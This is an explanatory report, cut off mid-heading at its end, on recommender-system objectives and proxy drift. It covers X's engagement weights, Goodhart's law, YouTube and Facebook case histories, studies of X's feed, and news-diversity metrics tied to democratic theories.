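# Recommender objectives other than engagement, and whether they resist proxy drift

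## How does a recommender choose, and what is proxy drift?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person, from a stock far too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. Social media feeds, video home pages and news apps all use one. Facebook's Feed serves more than two billion people, most of whom have more posts waiting than they could browse in a session, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching.

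Engagement data is plentiful and easy to record, but engagement is only a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what somebody actually wants, such as a satisfied user, a returning customer or a well-informed public. Public broadcasters, publishers and some platforms have therefore tried to rank for other things, including a variety of viewpoints, users' own ratings of what was worth their time, and approval from people who usually disagree. But a ranking program needs a number, so each of these aims also has to be represented by a proxy, and that proxy may go wrong too.

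### From request to feed

X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed how its recommender works in unusual detail. In August 2026 the company released the code that ranks and filters its default feed, For You, along with the weights it gives different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog post, traces a single request through the code. Its writer read the repository with the help of AI, so the finer details deserve some caution.

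When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a retrieval model, which converts the user's history and the available posts into learned numerical representations and searches for promising matches. Past engagement therefore shapes the pool before any scoring begins, and later steps can't add a post that retrieval missed.

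A second model then makes about sixty separate predictions for each candidate. How likely is this user to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it? How many seconds will the user spend on it? The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $k$ indexes the kinds of action. $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $k$ on item $i$ or, for viewing time, the predicted amount. The company chooses the weight $w_k$, which is positive for actions it wants and negative for actions it doesn't want. The whole formula is called the *value function*.

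In X's August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the same 40-to-1 ratio between copying a link and liking. If a user has a 20% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying the link, multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. For post B the chances are 5%, 4% and 0.5%, which gives 0.025 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.325. Post B ranks higher, even though the user is four times less likely to like it. If there were also a 0.1% chance that the user reports post B, its score would drop by 0.234 to 0.091, below post A's.

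The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. JOPR makes this point to rebut the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is usually small and needs a large weight to affect the order of posts.

After computing the sum, X's system does *re-ranking*, which reorders the scored list to meet some further aim. An author's second post in the list keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system may raise one post from a small account to around the fifteenth slot, to help new authors reach an audience. A diversification step then trades score against similarity among roughly the top 150 posts, using a parameter currently set to 0.65 (at 1, only score would count). The system keeps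 50 posts, visibility checks remove some of them, and the user gets 35. The software that places ads may then reorder posts to keep the ads next to suitable ones.

Other platforms differ in detail, but the weighted sum is common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a typical ranker as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of additional terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, many of them from seven large platforms, and it mixes public evidence with what participants recalled from inside their companies. Twitter's 2023 formula took the same form, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* explained at the time. Platforms change the weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's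 *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, and Twitter had already updated its published file once by the time the institute wrote about it.

### Four levels at which a target can sit

"The platform maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, from the formula inside the ranker to the company's goals.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
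|---|---|---|
| Value function | The order of items in a feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch | Whether a change ships, usually after an experiment of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, item views or quality |
| Holdback | Whether a team met its goal over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who never received its changes | Change in item views, daily active users or quality |
| Topline | The goals of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking items |

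The group without the changes is a *holdout*. It lets a company see lasting effects that a two-week experiment would miss, above all on *retention*, which is whether users keep returning over weeks or months.

A team can rank items by one objective but use another to decide which changes to launch. According to Twitter's documentation for its 2023 formula, quoted in the unofficial *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so that each action, such as a like or reply, contributed about equally to the score. They later adjusted the weights "to optimize for platform metrics". Similarly, if a feed's formula includes a diversity or quality term but the team keeps only the changes that raise clicks within two weeks, then after enough launches the team will have optimised the feed for clicks.

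The level also affects which changes look good. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout. A team judging the change by watch time at two or three weeks would have had grounds to drop it, even though the three-month result favored keeping it. Facebook did roughly the reverse, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more items, and most other measures of activity were up too, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases the reported effect changed sign over time, though Cunningham and colleagues report them second-hand, from books and leaked company documents, so the design of the experiments is hard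 to check.

Working out which weights serve long-term retention is a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can test only a few combinations of weights. Observational data are plentiful but confounded, since users who comment a lot also differ from other users in many other ways. Companies therefore rely on short-run measures, and each level ends up as a rough proxy for the one above it.

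### Three ways a target can fail

*Mis-specification* means that a target fails to express the aim even before anyone optimises it. Some platforms ask users whether a post was "worth your time". Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely answer such questions below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar that does little to separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile. The question is therefore a mis-specified target if the aim is to find excellent items.

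*Proxy drift* is the gap that opens between a proxy and what it stands for when a system is trained or selected to raise the proxy. It can happen even if the proxy was a good measure at first. For example, clicks on a video service may track enjoyment fairly well until the service starts ranking by clicks. Producers notice and make their thumbnails more lurid, and clicks go up while enjoyment stays the same or falls. In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time.

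*Displacement* occurs when a target remains sound but loses its influence. If a feed has an accurate quality classifier and its engineers raise the weight on replies tenfold, the classifier itself is unchanged but now hardly affects what people see. X's code contains a small example of a term with no influence, a slot for whether the user will pause on a post, which has a weight of zero. Facebook's holdout deliberately displaced the quality terms for one group of users by removing their effect while keeping their meaning.

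The three problems need different fixes. A mis-specified target needs a better measure. A drifting target needs to be rechecked against the aim, and perhaps needs less optimisation pressure or better defences against gaming. Displacement has to be fixed by whoever controls the weights and the launch decisions, and an audit that checks only how well a metric is defined will miss it.

Real cases often combine mis-specification and drift. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders learn mostly from fast, emotional reactions because these are the easiest to observe and predict, even where they differ from what people want on reflection. This report calls that mis-specification. She also describes a feedback loop in which behaviour becomes training data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm selects what people see,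 and exposure changes behaviour again. This loop can cause drift. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda but doesn't provide new measurements of how much each part contributes.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general idea behind proxy drift predates recommenders. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version is Strathern's, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes, and says that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the problem more tightly as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four forms, which often occur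 together.

In the *regressional* form, picking items with high proxy scores also picks items whose scores are high by luck. If an editor promotes the article with the highest predicted rating among ten thousand, readers will usually rate it somewhat lower than predicted.

In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, watch time may track enjoyment well between ten minutes and an hour a day, but not at all at six hours.

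In the *causal* form, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. If people who comment return more often because they were already keen, prompting everyone else to comment will increase comments but bring back few additional users.

In the *adversarial* form, other people respond to the measure to further their own aims. Twitter users have reported posts and accounts to help themselves or a cause, and some platforms now cap how much such signals count.

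In the regressional form, the proxy is $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the true value and $\varepsilon$ is error independent of $G$. If both follow bell curves with equal spread, an item whose proxy score is 4 points above average will on average be only 2 points above average in true value. This shortfall is harmless, since choosing by $M$ still beats choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this form as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the error can discount for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change suddenly as optimisation increases.

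Optimizing a proxy harder can be wasteful or harmful, depending on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the error follows a bell curve. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous true values, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring items. Recommenders show people almost only top-scoring items. The thick-tailed case is worth taking seriously because attention online is very unequally spread, although a skewed distribution of clicks does not by itself prove that the *error* in clicks has a thick tail.

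### A test for drift

Evidence that a target has drifted, or has held up, should meet three conditions:

1. The platform actually optimised the proxy, by ranking on it, training on it or choosing launches by it.
2. Somebody measured the aim independently of the proxy.
3. Users and producers had time to adapt.

When a diversity score is only displayed on a dashboard, the recommender is not optimising for it. Even if the score measures diversity well there, that is little evidence that it would still do so as part of the recommender's value function.

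Independent measurement is easy to get wrong. Several platforms train models to predict how users would answer a survey about each item, then rank items by the prediction. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. A rise in predicted answers is therefore weak evidence of a rise in real ones. Data on what users saw can also mislead. Suppose a feed shows items with a high combined score for engagement and quality. An item with low engagement will appear only if its quality is high, so engagement and quality will tend to be negatively correlated among the items shown, even if they are unrelated across all available items. Measuring how a proxy relates to its aim therefore requires a sample of items that the ranking did not select.

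In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and drew on what users said about the posts. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group. This is good evidence of a gap between engagement and what users value, but a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the gap was there from the beginning or widened as Twitter optimised for engagement.

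Time to adapt is the condition ordinary experiments are least likely to meet. Launch tests last a week or two, but the YouTube and Facebook effects took months or years to change sign. The people who make the videos and write the headlines also have no reason to change what they make if a test changes the ranking for only 1% of users, because they still get nearly all their attention under the old rules. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues about long-running experiments with chronological feeds, but those experiments measured effects on viewers only.

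A short test can therefore give stronger evidence against a proxy than for it. If the proxy diverges from an independently measured aim within two weeks of optimisation, that counts against the proxy. But a proxy that still tracks the aim after two weeks may diverge later, because the people with most to gain from gaming it may not have started yet.

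## What drift has engagement ranking produced?

Engagement ranking is the existing approach that any alternative has to beat, and it is good at keeping people on a service. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed on some users, their time on the site fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended, according to a 2018 internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. People would therefore probably use a platform less if it dropped engagement ranking, and the case for dropping it depends on how far engagement has drifted from what people want. YouTube and Facebook have the most instructive histories, because each replaced one engagement target with another that it believed was better.

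### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube designed its suggestions to bring in views. Meyerson explained in *YouTube Now*, a post for video makers, that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not anybody then watched them, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. YouTube gives another example in a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail, finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and has to keep trying other videos. Each wrong video adds a view, so the count goes up because the viewer can't find the right one.

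In March 2012, YouTube launched recommendations built around watch time. Views immediately dropped by 20%, while total viewing time rose. Within months, video makers were trying to work out the new formula. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. Meyerson told both groups that this wouldn't help, because the system measured the whole viewing session, not just one video. He may have been right, but their attempts were still an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

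Watch time also became a company-wide goal. YouTube set out to reach one billion hours a day by the end of 2016, a tenfold increase, and got there that October, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that summarises John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. This looks like drift, since watch time was supposed to favour what people really wanted to watch and had let lurid material back in. But YouTube has published no count of such videos from before 2012, so outsiders can't tell whether watch time made them more common or merely failed to remove them.

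The two accounts of the demotion differ, though watch time ends up higher in both. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on Doerr's book, report the early dip in watch time and the later recovery. YouTube's post mentions only a rise, of 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with no demotion. In April 2019, the Los Angeles Times reported that YouTube was working on another target, "quality watch time", but had not settled how to calculate it.

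Before 2019, YouTube's ranking found audiences for some "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules. After YouTube began demoting them that year, Americans' viewing of them through recommendations, outside the channels they subscribed to, fell by 70%. YouTube denies that bad material is especially engaging, and points out in a post that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. An average over every upload can't settle this, because a recommender promotes only the few items with the highest scores. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people on Facebook engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

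### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called *meaningful social interactions*, so that users would see more from friends and family and less from businesses, brands and media. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being. The new target seemed better than time spent, a measure by which an hour of idle scrolling scores as highly as an hour of conversation with friends.

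But a ranking program can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook scored posts by the actions they drew. *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a blog post about the leaked documents, explains that shares, comments and other reactions counted for more than likes. Emoji reactions already had extra weight. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reported that the ranking treated each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as worth five likes. Counting only likes and emoji reactions, a post likely to draw 30 angry faces would therefore outscore one likely to draw 100 likes.

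In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were the ones going viral, which gave BuzzFeed a reason to make more of them. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the complaint from leaked documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Facebook's own researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which was making the feed "an angrier place".

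Facebook's score was mis-specified from the start, because it counted a furious comment as the kind of social interaction Facebook wanted. Drift followed as publishers and political parties learned what the score rewarded and produced more of it. The evidence for this drift is better than usual, since Facebook ranked posts by the score and producers had months to respond. The evidence for its size is weaker, because the press accounts rely on internal memos and on complaints from people with an interest in the outcome, and they don't measure users' well-being before and after.

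Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects to press coverage of the angry emoji that suggested Facebook wanted anger. The extra weight applied to all five new emojis, so the article calls the result an unintended consequence. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. However, Facebook's motives don't matter much to the question of drift, and the totals can mislead because "love" may have moved far more posts overall while "angry" decided which political posts rose. One employee had warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Nieman Lab (2021) noted that posts likely to draw emoji reactions were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait.

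In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts, where that target had done the most harm. Its leaders decided that this wasn't enough and moved towards muting recommendations of political content altogether, according to a later Wall Street Journal report quoted by the Election Law Blog. Facebook's original emphasis on friends and family has faded too. Only 17% of what people see there now comes from friends or accounts they follow, according to *The Missing Link*, a paper on how new institutions could improve online reading. This shift may be displacement, or Facebook may simply have changed its mind about what to prioritize.

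### What engagement selects when nothing restrains it

Feeds in daily use combine engagement with other ranking terms, which makes it hard to see what engagement does by itself. Facebook's holdout, a group of users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms, comes closer to showing this. Those users were more active at first but less active after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, removing the clickbait and "adsfarm" terms made the most difference.

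The holdout probably understates the problem, since publishers had no reason to produce more clickbait for so few users. The experiment also measured only activity, and a feed could keep people coming back for years while misinforming them.

Several other internal and public counts point the same way:

- In 2019 a Facebook analysis found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main method was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement.
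- In 2020 another internal analysis found that the top 1–2% of posts by reach scored worse than average when Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world.
- In 2021 and 2022 Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material copied.

These figures cover only posts that had already done well in the feed, so they are weak evidence about posts in general, but they do describe what many people saw.

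Drift can also happen when no producer changes anything. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news ranking in which each click adds one point to an article's popularity. After clicking, a reader may also "highlight" the article, which adds another 100 points in the strongest setting. Readers with extreme views highlight more often than moderates, so the articles they prefer climb the list. Moderates then click those articles because they are near the top, which raises them further.

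The researchers estimated readers' habits in one experiment, simulated the feedback loop with 250 artificial readers at a time, and then ran it with human participants. Strong rewards for highlighting, combined with separate rankings for left, centre and right, made people's reading more extreme and more polarised. The human experiment changed both features at once, so only the simulations show what each contributes. Counting one highlight as a hundred clicks is also an extreme setting. Still, a few ordinary reading habits are enough to start the loop, and users of real feeds have the same habits.

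### What the feed on X amplifies

X offers users both a chronological feed of accounts they follow and the algorithmic For You feed, so outsiders can compare the two. Milli and colleagues compared them using what people said about individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used people's general values instead, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026).

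The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, who each completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and preserving nature. A browser extension collected both feeds, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. For each value, the researchers estimated how strongly its presence in a post from a followed account was associated with X promoting that post into For You. They ranked the values by this estimate and compared the ranking with each user's own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated.

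| Compared with users' stated values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | no party difference | no party difference |
| What X amplifies | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they like | not given | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they repost | not given | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they reply to | not given | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that roughly suit their values, and X then promotes the posts that suit them less. The effect is modest, and close to zero for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and negative for Democrats (−0.199). The amplification estimates also seem to come from regressions that pool users. If so, a negative correlation may mean that X favours tradition and conformity over caring in every user's feed, rather than that it has learned to show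 each person what they dislike.

Replies are the likely cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Twitter's published formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and in the August 2026 code the ratio is still ten to one. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, X will predict more such replies and show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say they haven't tested this causally. They also had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies if the paper's overall reply share of 6.8% applies.

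Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the university's summary of the study, goes further than the paper. It says feeds move further from users' concerns as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study collected each feed over a short period and can't show movement over time. It also says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found this only for Democrats' replies. A related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports a milder reading. It reordered feeds by users' chosen values and found almost no correlation with the engagement order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). So engagement ranking seems largely unrelated to what people say they value, though for some people it seems to work against those values.

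*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that each of several hundred American users would see in X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27%, against 22% in the chronological feed), as well as more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33% against 32%).

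The fall in news is large and hard to dismiss. The conservative tilt is smaller and its cause less certain, because the comparison involves X's whole ranking system, not only its engagement terms. Gauthier and colleagues allow that the owner's preferences may matter, although an earlier study found a tilt to the right when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

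### A chronological feed is not a clean baseline

Meta's experiments during the 2020 American election seem to contradict this. Academics working with the company moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for about three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Similarly, Twitter users on the chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day.

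This is probably because these platforms weren't ranking by engagement alone. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues make this argument at length in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Several of them worked on policy at Instagram. They say it uses surveys alongside engagement and won't recommend sensational or misleading posts, however much engagement those posts attract. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that most platforms put substantial weight on quality.

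This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that switching off the algorithm would clean up the feed, but a poor defence of engagement as a target. If Meta's feed contained less junk because engineers had added terms to reduce it, those engineers had found that ranking on predicted engagement alone let more of it through. Meta's result shows that a ranking with those corrections did better than no ranking. Facebook's own holdout is the more relevant comparison, because it removed the corrections and kept the engagement terms. In that test, the clickbait terms mattered most.

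### Do these feeds change what people think?

There is less evidence on attitudes, and it is more contested. Meta's 2020 experiments found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reported later research which found that YouTube's recommendations don't necessarily lead people down radicalising "rabbit holes", though the researchers thought this might be due to the company's 2019 changes. Because the research began after those changes, it provides little evidence about the effects of the earlier ranking.

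Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on political views when they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those told to switch to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine also moved towards the Kremlin's. An index of all the policy and news questions showed a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't change their views.

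The proposed explanation for this asymmetry is that the algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, whom they follow and keep seeing after switching it off. Users who had switched to the algorithm did follow more such accounts. If this explanation is right, Meta's null result is weak evidence about whether its algorithm had already influenced people, since Meta only switched it off. But the positive finding comes from about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer, all of whom had chosen a chronological feed beforehand. They may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

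Neither experiment found any change in *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Ranking can apparently change it, since researchers did so by raising or lowering hostile political posts in X's feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week test of different feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network. But nobody has shown that the platforms' own engagement ranking has made people like their opponents less.

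There is good evidence that engagement ranking has drifted toward bait on YouTube, outrage and copied posts on Facebook, and less news on X. An alternative objective meant to improve the content of a feed would address a problem that researchers and companies have measured many times. Supporters who also claim that it will make users less hostile or change their politics need separate evidence, because it is still disputed whether engagement ranking has harmed users in these ways.

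## How are exposure diversity and viewpoint balance defined and measured?

Instead of ranking by engagement alone, a recommender can aim for *exposure diversity*, the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints it shows its users. This can differ from the variety a newsroom publishes and from what people go on to read. *Viewpoint balance* is narrower and means that political or social positions appear in a stated proportion, such as half and half. The formulas for measuring them rest on different basic assumptions about, for example, whether two readers should see the same news.

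### Three simple measures

The usual formula in recommender research is *intra-list distance*, the average difference between the items in a single list. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, traces the standard version to a 2011 paper by Vargas and Castells:

$$\text{ILD}(R) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} d(i_k, i_l)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in the list $R$, and $d(i_k, i_l)$ is the distance between two items, often running from 0 for identical items to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose the distance is 0 when two articles share a topic and 1 when they don't. In a list of eight articles on politics and two on sport, 16 of the 45 pairs mix the two topics, so the list scores 0.36. An even split scores 0.56, and ten articles on ten topics score 1. That last list would get the top score even if all ten articles praised the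 same party, or if none were about politics.

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance, so it could compare viewpoints, but in news research it often compares words. Vrijenhoek used it with word counts to evaluate four modern news recommenders, and all four scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Two news articles rarely share much vocabulary, so the measure barely distinguished the systems. It also doesn't account for what the reader saw yesterday or what else was in the news, and it doesn't show how much diversity is enough.

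*Catalogue coverage* describes a whole service instead of one list. It is the share of available items that the recommender shows to at least one user:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_u R_u\right|}{|S|}$$

Coverage is the share of the supply $S$, everything the recommender could have chosen, that appears in the list $R_u$ of at least one user $u$. On a site with 1,000 articles that shows ten to each of 100 readers, coverage is 100% if no two readers share an article, even if each reader's ten articles all take the same side. It is only 1% if everyone gets the same ten articles, even when those ten were chosen to span the political range.

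*Popularity share* is the share of recommendations that go to the most popular items, for example the top tenth by clicks. If $T$ is that set of items, then

$$\text{popularity share} = \frac{\sum_u |R_u \cap T|}{\sum_u |R_u|}$$

A low figure means the recommender is suggesting little-seen material, known as the "long tail". However, a little-seen article may be neither different nor worth reading. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, give the weather forecast as an example of something that can be new to a reader but not a welcome surprise. Popularity also partly reflects what the site promoted earlier, so changes to the front page can change the figure even when readers' tastes stay the same.

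### What is the diversity for?

Much of the appeal of these three measures is that they apply to songs and films as easily as to news. But a newsroom usually wants diversity for a purpose, such as an informed electorate, and that purpose affects which kind of diversity it needs. In 2019, Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law set out four possible purposes, each based on a different theory of democracy.

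In the *liberal* model, people know best what they need, and a recommender should help them find it. It should also keep them informed about the main public issues, especially before an election. Beyond that, it can recommend only cat videos and celebrity news if that is what they choose.

The *participatory* model gives citizens more responsibility, since they should help run their community and keep up with politics. Readers can get different articles, as long as these cover the same topics, at a level that suits each reader and in an engaging tone. Viewpoints should appear roughly in proportion to their weight in society.

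In the *deliberative* model, people form opinions by comparing them with opposing ones. A recommender should therefore focus on issues under public debate, give the competing positions equal space, and favour calm, impartial writing.

Supporters of the *critical* model object that calm and civil debate can hide inequality. They want a recommender to show the views of people the mainstream media neglect, even when those people are angry or provocative. But Vrijenhoek's account of the model excludes hate speech and conspiracy theories.

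The four models lead to different feeds for the same person. If a reader clicks only on football, a liberal recommender can keep showing football. A participatory one would add coverage of the national budget, perhaps explained simply. A deliberative one would add arguments for and against the budget, and a critical one might add an angry piece by someone who stands to lose benefits under it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to each media company and don't rank the four.

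### Five measures based on these theories

To turn the theories into numbers, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures.

*Calibration* compares the mix of topics in a reader's recommendations with the mix in their reading history. The original version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one set of proportions lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(r \,\|\, q) = \sum_c r(c) \log \frac{r(c)}{q(c)}$$

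where $r(c)$ is the share of category $c$ in the history and $q(c)$ its share in the recommendations. The result is zero if the two mixes are identical and has no upper limit. The same formula can compare how difficult the articles are to read. Calibration needs topic labels and a reading history, which is a problem for news sites because most of their visitors aren't logged in.

*Fragmentation* measures how much users' lists differ in the events they cover. Software or staff first group articles about the same event into a story. The metric then compares users' lists in pairs, giving more weight to agreement near the top, and subtracts the overlap from 1. With 100,000 users there are about five billion pairs, so in practice evaluators have to sample them.

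*Activation* estimates whether articles are likely to stir people to act. Sentiment software scores each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The sign is dropped so that only the strength of feeling counts, and the average for the recommended articles is compared with the average for all available articles. The measure rests on the assumption that strong language moves readers to act, although anger makes some people withdraw.

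*Representation* compares the mix of opinions in the recommendations with a chosen mix. This requires identifying the opinions in each article and deciding how they relate to each other, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues call extremely complex even for humans. In the meantime, they suggest counting mentions of politicians and parties, which is much easier but doesn't distinguish articles that attack a politician from those that support her.

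*Alternative Voices* is about who speaks or appears in the articles. It compares how often the recommender picks up mentions of people from minority or marginalised groups with how often it picks up mentions of everyone else:

$$\text{Alternative Voices} = \frac{q^+/p^+}{q^-/p^-}$$

$q^+$ and $p^+$ count mentions of people from protected groups in the recommendations and in the supply, and $q^-$ and $p^-$ do the same for other people. If the supply has 100 mentions of people from protected groups and 900 of others, and the recommendations have 5 and 95, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.106, or about 0.47. Mentions of people from protected groups are therefore recommended at less than half the rate of other mentions. The paper's text describes the ratio the other way round, but the formula is clear. The data are sensitive and hard to get right, because software that infers a person's gender or ethnicity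 from a name makes many mistakes and can exclude the people it is meant to count.

The table gives the level that each theory calls for. A dash means that it has no stated preference.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topics | Close to history | Further from history | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Close to history | Close to history | – | – |
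| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion to society | Equal | Inverse of society |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A liberal publisher would therefore welcome a rise in fragmentation, while a deliberative one would want to reduce it. The disagreement also affects the simple measures. On the site with 100% coverage, no two readers shared an article. Its fragmentation score would be at the maximum if each article was also about a different event, but could be low if many articles covered the same few events.

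### How RADio puts them on one scale

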